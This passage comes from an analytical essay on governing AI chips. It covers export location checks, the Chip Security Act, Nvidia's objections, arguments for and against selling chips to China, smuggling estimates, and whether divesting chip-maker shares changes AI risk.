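away. A reply after one thousandth of a second puts it within 100 kilometres. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country, but too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. A location also doesn't reveal who is using the chip, which matters because people can rent chips from another continent.

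### What American law would require

The United States is close to requiring checks of this kind on exported chips. The Senate text of the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips sold abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. In June, the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published a version that members could attach to the annual defence bill. It set a one-year deadline and called for any mechanism "that enables reliable verification" of whether someone had illegally diverted a chip.

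House and Senate leaders have since agreed to put the measure in the defence bill, along with two bills on exports to China. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December. The measure is not yet law. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65 per cent. That estimate may be too low, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

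How much the government would learn from the act depends on which checks the Commerce Department accepts. As drafted, the act could rely on inspections, statements by companies or signals from the chips. Statements are less reliable than signals, which are measurements, because they depend on the company's honesty and the penalty for lying. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, notes that the House version would also let the department record the location and end user of every exported chip it covers. Those records would amount to a national register, but only of exports. The government would learn nothing new about the chips in American data centres, where most AI chips are and where the leading American labs do much of their work. The act is aimed at smuggling, though it would create some of the tools for supervising AI.

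Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the act, plans to go further with a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect.

### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia has objected most strongly to remote control. When some policymakers suggested switches that could disable exported chips, the company replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It argued that any such feature would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* extends the objection to location checks, which it says would also introduce weaknesses into the systems that use the chips.

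Someone who stole control of a switch that can shut down a hospital's or an ally's data centre could do great damage, which is a good objection to building one. The objection is weaker against a location check, because a chip that only answers a timing signal gives an outsider much less to exploit, though any added feature needs testing.

The industry has also argued that tracking might not work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster has since said that Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays Foster's interview with *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the representatives put nothing in writing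 and that Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs to use a tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits, and Nvidia will keep checking customers' sites after delivery. The announcement makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, although a tool that customers run for an audit is less demanding than a mechanism in every chip. Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 GPUs. Even if all of them were as powerful as a B300, they would equal only about 1.5 per cent of estimated American output for 2026. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or which chips it covers.

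### How governments could lose the option

Supervision may become impossible if governments wait too long. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 developments that could prevent governments from restraining AI, even if they all agreed that they should. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which produced the draft international agreement, and uses that agreement as the model for what governments might want to do. The analysis still applies to milder policies, because a government that wants to steer or slow AI needs much the same ability to monitor chips as one that wants to stop it.

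Barnett also rates how hard each development would be to reverse:

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new methods that need far less compute; the training of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of such a model; the release of models that can operate without people |
| Difficult to reverse | Existing chips that governments can't track; new chip production that they can't track; effective training across scattered sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; a less favourable balance of power between states |
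| Reversible | Chip monitoring that governments can't trust; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal of inspections; weak deterrence |

"Catastrophically dangerous" models here include those that could do large-scale harm directly and those that could substantially help someone build one that would. Once such a model exists, its owner can't prove to a rival state that every copy is gone, and governments would have to supervise the chips used to run models as well as those used to train them. That is a far bigger task, because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train may run on a few.

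All five of the nearly irreversible losses concern knowledge or software. In a table, Barnett rates the spread of chips as only difficult to reverse, but writes in the text that widespread proliferation "might be effectively irreversible". The milder rating seems more plausible for chips in known countries, because they wear out within years and their owners need replacements from the same few makers. So for an investor, extra chips may do more lasting damage to supervision by speeding up research whose results nobody can take back than by ending up in the wrong place.

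How long the option lasts depends heavily on algorithmic progress. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 H100s to train today, and governments leave clusters of up to 16 unsupervised, as the draft agreement would. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *k* each year, 16 chips could do the same training in the same time after

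$$t = \frac{\ln(100{,}000/16)}{\ln k} \text{ years}$$

This gives about eight years if *k* is 3 and about two if *k* is 60. Supervision of large data centres could therefore be a lasting policy or a very brief one, and the evidence doesn't show which.

Barnett sees no clear sign that would warn governments before they lost the option, so recommends acting early. Governments would track existing chips, pay for better monitoring and encourage small buyers to rent chips from large cloud providers instead of owning them. They would also keep the supply chain concentrated by allowing chip-making equipment to go only to places likely to accept inspections later.

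The weakness of this argument is that it would justify acting early at any date, however remote the danger. Its supporters can reply that the first steps are cheap, which is probably true of a register of chips. Keeping the industry concentrated is more expensive because it protects the high prices of companies such as Nvidia, and it also leaves the world dependent on factories in Taiwan. It is also the opposite of what a competition authority would advise about investment. Money that helps a new foundry compete with TSMC makes supervision harder if the foundry is somewhere inspectors can't go, even if it produces few chips. The same amount of extra production at TSMC would add almost no places to inspect.

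### The comparison with controlled medicines

In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander compares chip regulation to the American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Drug factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections, and pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors in the state can consult. Plan A would give chip factories, large buyers and data centres similar duties, and a buyer would need permission to resell chips.

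The medicines remain cheap: a month's supply of Xanax costs about $14. Alexander guesses that supervision would raise the price of AI chips by a few per cent, while the price of a given amount of computing power falls by 30 per cent a year. At that rate, falling prices would cancel out a 5 per cent increase in about seven weeks. Alexander admits that the medicine rules also have worse effects, including excessive paperwork, missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages.

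The predicted rise in how strictly governments regulate chip making, from about the 50th percentile to the 95th, is based on three guesses. Alexander guessed a rise from the 40th to the 75th, a chip expert from the 20th to the 95th, and Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, from the 60th to the 97th. On average, they guessed a rise from the 40th to the 89th. The expert expected by far the largest change, so people in the industry may feel the rules more than Alexander's summary suggests.

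Chip factories should be easier to regulate than medicine factories, because there are fewer of them and their owners are large companies with many lawyers. But the comparison gives less reason to think that supervision would prevent a catastrophe. The American opioid epidemic began largely with prescription painkillers, which licensed companies made and sold under these rules. Manufacturers and distributors reported their shipments to a federal database, but the government did too little to enforce the rules, and deaths rose for years. A system that fails to stop some pills from being diverted can still do a lot of good, because each pill harms few people. Supervision of chips has to meet a higher standard if a single large diversion could supply enough chips to train a dangerous model.

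Chips are also harder to regulate than pills, because a patient swallows a pill once, while a chip works for years and may have several owners and thousands of users. Plan A would eventually let either the United States or China halt the chips remotely. Nothing in the regulation of medicines resembles that, so the comparison does little to support remote shutdown, which is the kind of feature Nvidia objects to most.

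### Is verification hardware an exception?

A company that makes it possible to supervise AI chips might lower risk, even if most AI hardware companies raise it by adding chips. Its products could include location checks, seals that show whether someone has opened a server, or devices that distinguish training from ordinary use without exposing the owner's data. Barnett thinks governments should pay for such work in public laboratories, universities and private firms, or require chip makers to do it. Existing mechanisms are mostly prototypes, and they would have to withstand attacks by states before rival governments could rely on them.

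The money has to produce something that would not otherwise exist. There is serious doubt that funding location checks would do this, because Nvidia has already built a tool for them and gives it away (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). If the Chip Security Act passes, chip makers will have to pay for something similar anyway. An outside investor probably adds more by funding mechanisms that no company yet has a commercial reason to build, such as a way to prove what a chip has computed to the satisfaction of two rival states.

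A second doubt is that verification may increase the number of chips sold, because governments that trust the checks might allow exports they would otherwise have refused. By the inequality at the start of this section, if verification let total sales rise by 10 per cent, it would have to cut the average risk per chip by more than 9 per cent to reduce total risk. A mechanism that works should easily achieve this if the government acts on what it learns, but one that mainly reassures politicians would not.

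Security equipment that stops thieves from copying a dangerous model from a data centre lowers risk even if governments never agree to supervise anything, since a stolen model can run on a few chips. But labs already have a reason to buy this equipment, because they lose money when someone steals their models, so extra investment may change little.

Good evidence that a firm is an exception would include published tests of its product by independent experts as skilled as a state's attackers, and a commitment from a regulator or treaty body to use it. It would also help to know that the firm had failed to raise the money elsewhere, and that its customers were not buying the device mainly to win permission for larger chip sales. Nvidia's tracking tool has not met these conditions so far, and anyone who buys Nvidia shares to support it is mostly investing in a business that sells chips. The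 case for funding a specialist firm or a research grant is much better, though it depends on governments wanting the information and being willing to act on it.

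## The case for selling chips widely, and the dispute over China

People who want to restrict or supervise chip sales assume that keeping chips from some buyers makes the world safer. Supporters of wide sales think withholding chips often backfires, because a buyer who can't get American chips will pay someone else to make them.

They also point out that AI uses chips every time someone runs it, whether to read medical scans or write software, so the number of chips limits how many people it can help. That limit already mattered in early 2026. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes executives of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, who all reported more demand for computing capacity than they could meet. In a shortage, chips go to whoever pays most, which hurts poor countries and small firms.

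Sales also pay for the seller's next generation of chips. Designing a chip costs about the same whether the company sells ten thousand or ten million. If a design cost $5 billion and each chip earned $20,000 more than it cost to make, the company would have to sell 250,000 to break even. Losing a big market therefore leaves the company with less money for its next design and gives a rival more for its own. Nvidia also keeps customers because most AI programmers use CUDA, its programming tools, and moving their software to another company's chips takes work. But Chinese developers who can't buy from Nvidia have to do that work, which makes Huawei's chips easier for everyone to use.

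Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has made this case for years. In May 2025, he called American export controls a failure that had spurred on Chinese competitors, and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent. Huang has an obvious interest in selling more chips, but a falling share is what we would expect if the controls drove customers to local rivals. However, the controls also cut Nvidia's share directly by banning its best products.

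### Thompson's argument about Taiwan

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst who has lived on and off in Taipei for two decades, applies similar reasoning to war. His early 2025 Stratechery article *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* begins with American AI's dependence on factories in Taiwan, which China claims. China could destroy those factories with missiles without invading, but as long as it needs them too, it has a strong reason not to attack them.

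Thompson thinks American policy has been weakening that reason since 2018, when the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. In 2020 it stopped Huawei from having chips made at TSMC. China has since learned to manage with its own foundry, SMIC, while the American AI industry has come to need Taiwan more than ever. One can write the argument as a condition for an attack:

$$G + A > W + L$$

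Here *G* is what Beijing would gain by taking Taiwan, *A* the advantage of depriving America of chips, *W* the military and economic harm from a war, and *L* China's own loss of Taiwanese chips. Denying chips to China lowers *L*. It also raises *A*, because American AI becomes a greater military threat to a country that can't match it. Thompson adds that China's military position improves every year, so Beijing normally benefits from waiting, but it might do better to act sooner if the United States were about to gain a decisive advantage from AI.

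Thompson would therefore let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and let even Huawei manufacture at TSMC. But Thompson wants stricter controls on chip-making tools, because a customer with the right machines can build factories and stop depending on Taiwan. SMIC can't get extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so it makes Huawei's AI chips with older Western ones. Without these older machines, it could hardly make the chips at all. They can't print the finest patterns in one go, so SMIC prints some layers in four passes, each of which takes time and adds defects. If 20 layers needed four passes each, and each pass left 99.5 per cent of the chips intact, 67 per cent of the chips would survive (0.995<sup>80</sup>), compared with 90 per cent if each layer needed only one pass (0.995<sup>20</sup>).

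Thompson admits that the plan would "unleash China in terms of AI" and considers parts of it dangerous. The plan is meant to gain time while the United States subsidizes domestic factories for simple chips and, through Intel, for advanced ones.

The argument is probably right about the direction of the effect, but *L* may be small compared with *G* and *W*. Governments have often gone to war over territory at great economic cost, as Russia did in 2022 when it invaded Ukraine despite selling most of its gas exports to Europe. The tool ban also gives China a reason to develop its own tools, a drawback Thompson considers acceptable. China can also refuse to become dependent.

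A war that destroyed TSMC's factories would eliminate most of the world's capacity to make advanced chips, which would slow AI more than any treaty now under discussion. But a war between nuclear powers over AI chips is one of the catastrophes that people worried about AI risk are trying to prevent.

### Amodei's case for denial

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks the United States should not sell advanced chips to China at all. In a Bloomberg interview at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, which Stratechery quotes, he compared the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

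Amodei set out the reasoning in a 2025 essay about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Building AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything will take millions of chips. China can't make enough good chips in the next few years, when such AI may first appear. If the United States and its allies withhold theirs, only they will have the most powerful AI, at least for a while, and an authoritarian government won't be able to use it for military dominance. A lead would also make it easier for the leading labs to slow down and work on safety without being overtaken.

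Thompson replies that the comparison with nuclear weapons leaves out Taiwan. America now depends on chip factories there, within easy range of Chinese missiles, and it had no such dependence when it alone had the bomb. This objection is strongest if Amodei is right that advanced AI will soon decide who is militarily dominant, because China would then have a great deal to lose from being cut off and more reason to attack. If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, denying China chips would gain little but would also be unlikely to start a war. Thompson and Amodei therefore disagree less about AI than about how Beijing would behave if it were losing.

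Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, so Amodei also has a commercial interest, opposite to Huang's. Denying chips to China is also different from restraint, because it limits who gets the chips while American labs can still buy as many as they can. Huang told senators in December 2026 that America must win the global AI race, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). The opening statements in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) show that the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also wanted to win the race but drew the opposite conclusion about selling to China. For someone whose main worry is losing control of AI, either policy has the drawback of a faster race.

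### What Washington allowed and Beijing refused

The two governments have taken turns at blocking the same chips:

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for Nvidia's H20, which stops sales | |
| July and August 2025 | Allows H20 sales again, in return for 15 per cent of the revenue | Discourages companies from buying the H20 |
| January 2026 | Agrees to consider H200 sales case by case | |
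| August 2026 | | Lets in the first H200s, for ByteDance and Tencent |
| November 2026 | Requires licences for five more countries and limits remote access | Withholds approval for large-scale H200 imports |

The H20 is a slower chip that Nvidia designed to stay within the export limits. The H200 is more than six times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic. American officials used to presume they would refuse a licence for the H200. Since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January, they consider applications case by case if the chip scores below 21,000 on a measure that multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

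An exporter has to certify that sales to China won't delay orders from customers in the United States or use foundry capacity that would otherwise go to similar or better chips for American users. Its shipments of a given chip to China and Macau also can't exceed half the number it has shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory tests samples before export, and the buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

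If exporters meet these conditions, a chip sold to China either adds to the world's total or would otherwise have gone to a buyer in a third country, such as a French cloud company. The rule doesn't protect those buyers. The conditions cover foundry capacity but not high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is also scarce. Nvidia could delay Google's chips by buying memory for Chinese H200s without breaking either condition.

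In July, the American commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. The United States had approved ten Chinese buyers. When the first deliveries arrived, James (2026) wrote in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each buyer could reportedly purchase up to 100,000 H200s but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

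Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2 per cent of its revenue. Three weeks later it said that it had stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, then the interim chief executive, gave no reason. Nvidia's revenue has kept growing with very little from China, so the claim that Chinese sales pay for its next generation of chips is currently weak. The claim that Chinese sales would help pay for Huawei's next generation is stronger, because the Chinese market could make a large difference to Huawei.

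AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November. This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's figure of $2.4 billion, which would buy only about 80,000 H200s at their normal price of around $30,000. Unless most of the chips got there outside Nvidia's licensed sales, the stockpile is probably much smaller than 600,000.

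Washington offered China a good chip, the H200, but Beijing was holding it back from Chinese companies that wanted it, in order to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. This is the most direct evidence so far on the dependence argument, and it is mostly unfavourable. Thompson could fairly reply that the offer came after years of controls had led Beijing to distrust American supplies, that the H200 was already two generations old, and that Huawei still can't use TSMC. The episode therefore suggests that dependence is hard to restore once a government has decided to end it, but it doesn't show that selling freely from the start would have failed.

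### How many chips reach China anyway

Smuggling makes it harder to tell what denying chips to China has achieved. On 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) notes that he had never acknowledged this before. Huang blamed a complicated supply chain and said Nvidia had complied with the law.

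Senators wanted to know how many chips had gone to China but did not find out from Jensen Huang's testimony. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, considers this the most important gap in the testimony. In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, he describes how a Singapore company called Megaspeed got its chips. In late 2023, the United States extended its export controls to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later, a newly formed Singapore company took over Megaspeed, and four days after that Nvidia certified it as a cloud provider.

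Megaspeed had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It still won a commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent the money on AI chips. Its suppliers needed no licence to sell it the chips because it was nominally Singaporean. In June 2025, Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal list of companies not to sell to, but other Nvidia customers continued to supply it. Huang testified that Nvidia had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

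A billion dollars buys about 33,000 chips at $30,000 each, so one such company could account for a large part of the trade. The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smuggled sales go unreported. Even 10,000 chips would be enough for a serious training run, and several hundred thousand would have given China more computing power than Huawei was making.

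A Chinese company can also rent chips abroad without importing any, which until recently was often legal. Wise's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* explains that in May 2026 the American government confirmed that its licence rules for buying chips apply to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. In November it restricted renting too. It issued the new rule just as President Trump set off to meet President Xi. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often takes such steps before their meetings, so parts of the rule may be negotiable.

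According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. Exporters anywhere also need one if they know that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million on the measure by which an H200 scores about 15,800, which comes to

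$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ H100-equivalents}$$

because the H100 has the same score. If they did useful work 40 per cent of the time, 760 of these chips could train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 in about four months. That model is now far behind the frontier. The limit should therefore stop a Chinese lab from renting enough compute in one place for a frontier model, but a lab could still rent from several unconnected data centres and use each for experiments or for serving customers.

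The new licences could also test the dependence argument outside China. If Malaysian or Brazilian companies respond by ordering from Huawei, supporters of selling widely will have been right about those companies. Huawei currently has few chips to spare.

### Chinese chips and Chinese models

Feith cites an estimate that American companies will produce between 43 and 111 times as much AI computing power as Huawei in 2026. Leaders of Chinese labs say the chip shortage hurts them. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while American labs could devote huge amounts to research. He put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American labs within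 three to five years at 20 per cent at most. Lab leaders have reasons to exaggerate a shortage, such as winning government support, but admitting to one also makes a company look weaker to customers.

Chinese models trail American ones by much less than these production figures suggest. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that they had been seven months behind on average since 2023, and never more than 14. They are still some months behind. Chinese labs have narrowed the gap by renting and smuggling chips, using those they bought before the controls, and learning from published research and from American models.

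The gap between the best models is also a poor measure of how many people each country's labs can serve. If the United States had ten times as much compute as China and equally good models, it could run ten times as many AI agents. The controls have probably restricted how much AI China can use more than how good its best models are. This is a partial success for Amodei's purposes, because an army or economy that relies on AI needs to run many copies of it.

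Denying chips to China may also have sped up algorithmic progress everywhere, which Barnett rates as almost impossible to reverse. Stratechery argues that DeepSeek developed its very efficient methods partly in response to the chip ban, and that American labs, which had not needed such savings, would copy them. DeepSeek might have found the same methods even with more chips, since those methods also save money, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

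China is also investing heavily to replace what it can't buy. The trade association SEMI forecast that China would spend $38 billion on chip-making equipment in 2025, more than half as much as the roughly $70 billion expected from the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan combined. Much of this money goes to foreign toolmakers. The MATCH Act, one of the bills that Congress is about to attach to the defence bill, would follow Thompson's policy on tools by banning exports to China of the older ASML machines on which SMIC depends. Another of those bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would go against his policy on chips by keeping Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are a generation newer than the H200, out of China for at least 18 months.

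On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would restrict running a listed model on servers abroad but would let foreigners use it through a website or app. It would exempt technology that is already public and make licensing simpler for open-source releases. Exporters have to register in advance until the final list takes effect.

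The draft slightly weakens Huang's argument that countries without access to American chips will adopt Chinese systems. If Beijing makes it harder to export computing clusters, Huawei will be slower to supply them. How much slower depends on how readily officials grant licences, and the commerce ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable. The draft also shows that countries could lose access to Chinese models they rely on, just as they could lose access to American technology.

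### Manheim's doubts about production policy

In an Effective Altruism Forum post, David Manheim argues that production policy is too late if dangerous AI is near, and matters little if AI develops gradually, because the gains then go to whoever uses AI best, wherever the chips are. Manheim compares export bans to a tax because they raise the price of chips in the banned country. As long as the chips are worth much more there, he argues, someone will find a way to deliver them or rent them out. If American companies will pay twice as much for compute as Chinese companies, data centres will serve the American companies even if China makes all the chips.

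The argument also relies on cheap electricity. Manheim writes that chips a quarter as efficient as the best would still be better for running models in a country where power cost less than a quarter as much. This follows only if electricity is the main expense, but the hardware costs much more. An H100 and its share of the server and cooling draw about 1.3 kilowatts, so a year's power at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $900. The hardware costs perhaps $40,000 and lasts about five years, or $8,000 a year. A country with free electricity would save only about 10 per cent of the total.

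People who work on export controls gave Manheim other reasons to reconsider. Chips are harder to replace than oil or other commodities because so few companies can make them. Renting chips is a poor substitute for owning them because the United States can cut off a renter's access. The effects of export controls also arrive sooner than Manheim had assumed. Controls on chips can affect Chinese models within about two years, while controls on chipmaking tools take several years to affect chip production and another year or two to affect models. These points persuaded Manheim about export controls but not about policies to build more factories at home.

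Manheim's remaining worry is that if AI is close to escaping human control, the United States and China will need to cooperate to prevent it, and fighting over chips makes cooperation harder. This counts against denying China chips even if denial works. But having fewer chips could give China a reason to negotiate, since a country that is behind gains more from an agreement to slow down.

### Whether controls slow AI or only move it

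Someone who thinks that more chips raise AI risk needs to know what a control does to the world's total, as well as to China's. Suppose it stops *D* chips from reaching China. Other customers buy a share *r* of them instead, and China makes *N* more chips than it otherwise would have. The total then changes by

$$\Delta C = -(1-r)D + N$$

If the control blocks 500,000 H100-equivalents, other customers take 90 per cent of them and China responds by making 100,000 more, the world ends up with 50,000 more chips than it would have had without the control. During a shortage, other customers take nearly all the blocked chips, and many go to American labs that are nearer the frontier than their Chinese rivals. The control could then make the most advanced AI arrive sooner, although it would still keep some of that AI out of China.

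The best evidence that an export control slowed AI overall would be unsold capacity. After the control took effect, memory makers and TSMC would have spare memory and packaging capacity or would postpone expanding it, and Chinese chip output would stay close to what analysts had forecast without the control. Chinese labs would also train fewer large models, with no matching increase elsewhere. If the control only moved production, memory and packaging would remain sold out, American customers would get chips sooner, and Huawei's output would grow faster than expected.

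Nvidia's halt to H200 shipments is a small test of *r*. If the company's total output in early 2027 matches its earlier plans, other customers will have taken the capacity. *N* will be much harder to measure. China set out to make its own chips years before the first American controls on AI chips in 2022, so only part of its progress since then is a response to them.

Controls on chipmaking tools are more likely than controls on finished chips to reduce the world's total supply of chips. China would need years to replace ASML's machines, so *N* would be negative for a while, and the world would lose chips unless manufacturers elsewhere bought the machines and used them just as fully. Thompson and Amodei disagree about selling chips to China, but both want to keep these tools out of the country.

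## The case that buying or selling shares hardly matters

When someone sells Nvidia shares out of worry about AI, the shares only change hands. Unlike an export control, the sale doesn't directly stop any shipment of chips. Many economists, and many people who fear AI, therefore conclude that small shareholders can ignore the effect of their trades on AI risk. They can agree on this even if they disagree about whether the world should have more chips or fewer, because they think such trades barely change the number of chips.

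### How a share purchase could reach a chip maker

Apart from giving the buyer votes, a share purchase affects a company through the share price. Investors dislike risk, and each extra share of one company makes their savings depend more on it, so they will buy more only at a lower price. When some investors sell, the price therefore has to fall slightly to attract buyers, and when some buy, it rises slightly.

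A higher price helps a company that is issuing shares. At $100 a share, it has to issue 10 million shares to raise $1 billion. At $101 it needs only about 9.9 million, which leaves the existing owners with a larger part of the company. It can also buy another firm with fewer of its own shares, or pay its engineers in shares and keep its cash. For each dollar of shares that investors buy, the company gains roughly

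$$m \times s \times t \text{ dollars}$$

Here *m* is the rise in the company's total market value per dollar of purchases, *s* is the fraction of its own shares that it issues each year, and *t* is the number of years the higher price lasts. If *m* is 1, *s* is 0.5 per cent and *t* is one year, the company gains half a cent per dollar of purchases. If other investors push the price back down after a month, it gains a twenty-fourth of a cent. Large technology companies often buy back more shares than they issue, which makes *s* negative, so a higher price costs them money.

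A company that isn't issuing new shares may still respond to its share price. Managers deciding whether to build a factory compare its expected return with the cost of capital, the return investors demand for putting up the money. When the share price rises and expected profits stay the same, shareholders are accepting a lower return, so a factory that wasn't quite profitable enough before may now seem worth building. Divestment, or selling shares in companies one considers harmful, is supposed to have the opposite effect by raising the cost of capital.

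### Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate

The finance professors Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) estimate in *The Impact of Impact Investing* that divestment at its current level raises the targeted companies' cost of capital by only 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 of a percentage point. A company that had needed a return of 10 per cent would now need 10.0044 per cent.

They compared two imaginary stock markets. In one, all investors care only about return and risk. In the other, investors who own a fraction γ of all wealth refuse to hold "dirty" companies, so everyone else has to hold more of them. The refusal raises the dirty companies' cost of capital, relative to the others', by about

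$$\Delta R \approx \text{MRP} \times V \times \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \times (1-\rho^2)$$

MRP is the market risk premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over safe assets. *V* is the dirty companies' share of the market's value, and ρ is the correlation between their returns and those of the clean companies. When ρ is close to 1, the two groups are close substitutes, so investors will swap one for the other at almost the same price.

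For the inputs, Berk and van Binsbergen used an index of American companies that meet certain social and environmental standards, and counted the companies it leaves out as dirty. Those made up 27 per cent of the market, and the correlation was 0.93. With a risk premium of 6 per cent and 2 per cent of fund money in socially responsible funds,

$$\Delta R \approx 6\% \times 27\% \times \frac{0.02}{0.98} \times (1-0.93^2) \approx 0.44 \text{ basis points}$$

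Some industry groups say that as much as 33 per cent of money is invested in socially responsible ways. Using that figure would raise the result to 10.6 basis points. Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that divesting investors would need to own more than 80 per cent of the market to have a significant effect.

Chip makers are a narrower group than dirty companies, so other shares are poorer substitutes for them. Suppose they make up 15 per cent of the market, their correlation with the rest is 0.8, and 1 per cent of investors shun them. The formula then gives a rise of a third of a basis point in their cost of capital, or about $650,000 a year on a $20 billion factory. A manufacturer would be very unlikely to cancel the factory over that.

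Berk and van Binsbergen also looked for the effect in actual share prices between 2002 and 2021. When a company joined the screened index, its share price rose by an average of 0.24 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The data are too noisy to show whether the true effect on the cost of capital is half a basis point or several times that, but they show no sign of a large effect.

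Any effect may also fade. In research that the University of Colorado Boulder (2015) summarised, Davies and Van Wesep argue that people who divest earn lower and riskier returns than people who don't, so their share of wealth shrinks, and with it their influence on prices. Managers may even welcome a divestment campaign. For example, a manager who receives a fixed value of shares each year gets more shares while the price is low.

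### Christiano's higher estimate

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has a more favorable view of divestment. In *Analyzing divestment* (2019), he argues that it can be a cost-effective way to reduce a harmful company's activities, and that the first dollar of divestment is extremely effective. He suggests that an investor could give up less than $1 to cut such a company's output by more than $5.

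The reason is that the effect on the company grows in proportion to the amount sold, while the investor's own loss grows with its square. Berk and van Binsbergen's model has the same property. Take an investor with $100,000 in a $50 trillion market, of which $15,000 is in chip makers, and keep the assumptions above. If the investor sells all $15,000, the world's other shareholders will demand about $49 a year more from chip makers in total. The seller's portfolio is now less diversified, which is as bad as losing about $24 a year. If the investor sells only a tenth of the holding, the figures are $4.90 and 24 cents. For a fraction *f* of the holding,

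$$\frac{\text{extra return chip makers must offer}}{\text{cost to the seller}} = \frac{2}{f}$$

A seller's small size alone is no reason to dismiss a sale, since the seller's costs are small too. But $49 in extra returns doesn't mean that $49 less is spent on chips, because a manufacturer with more orders than it can fill will probably build the same factories anyway, often from its own profits.

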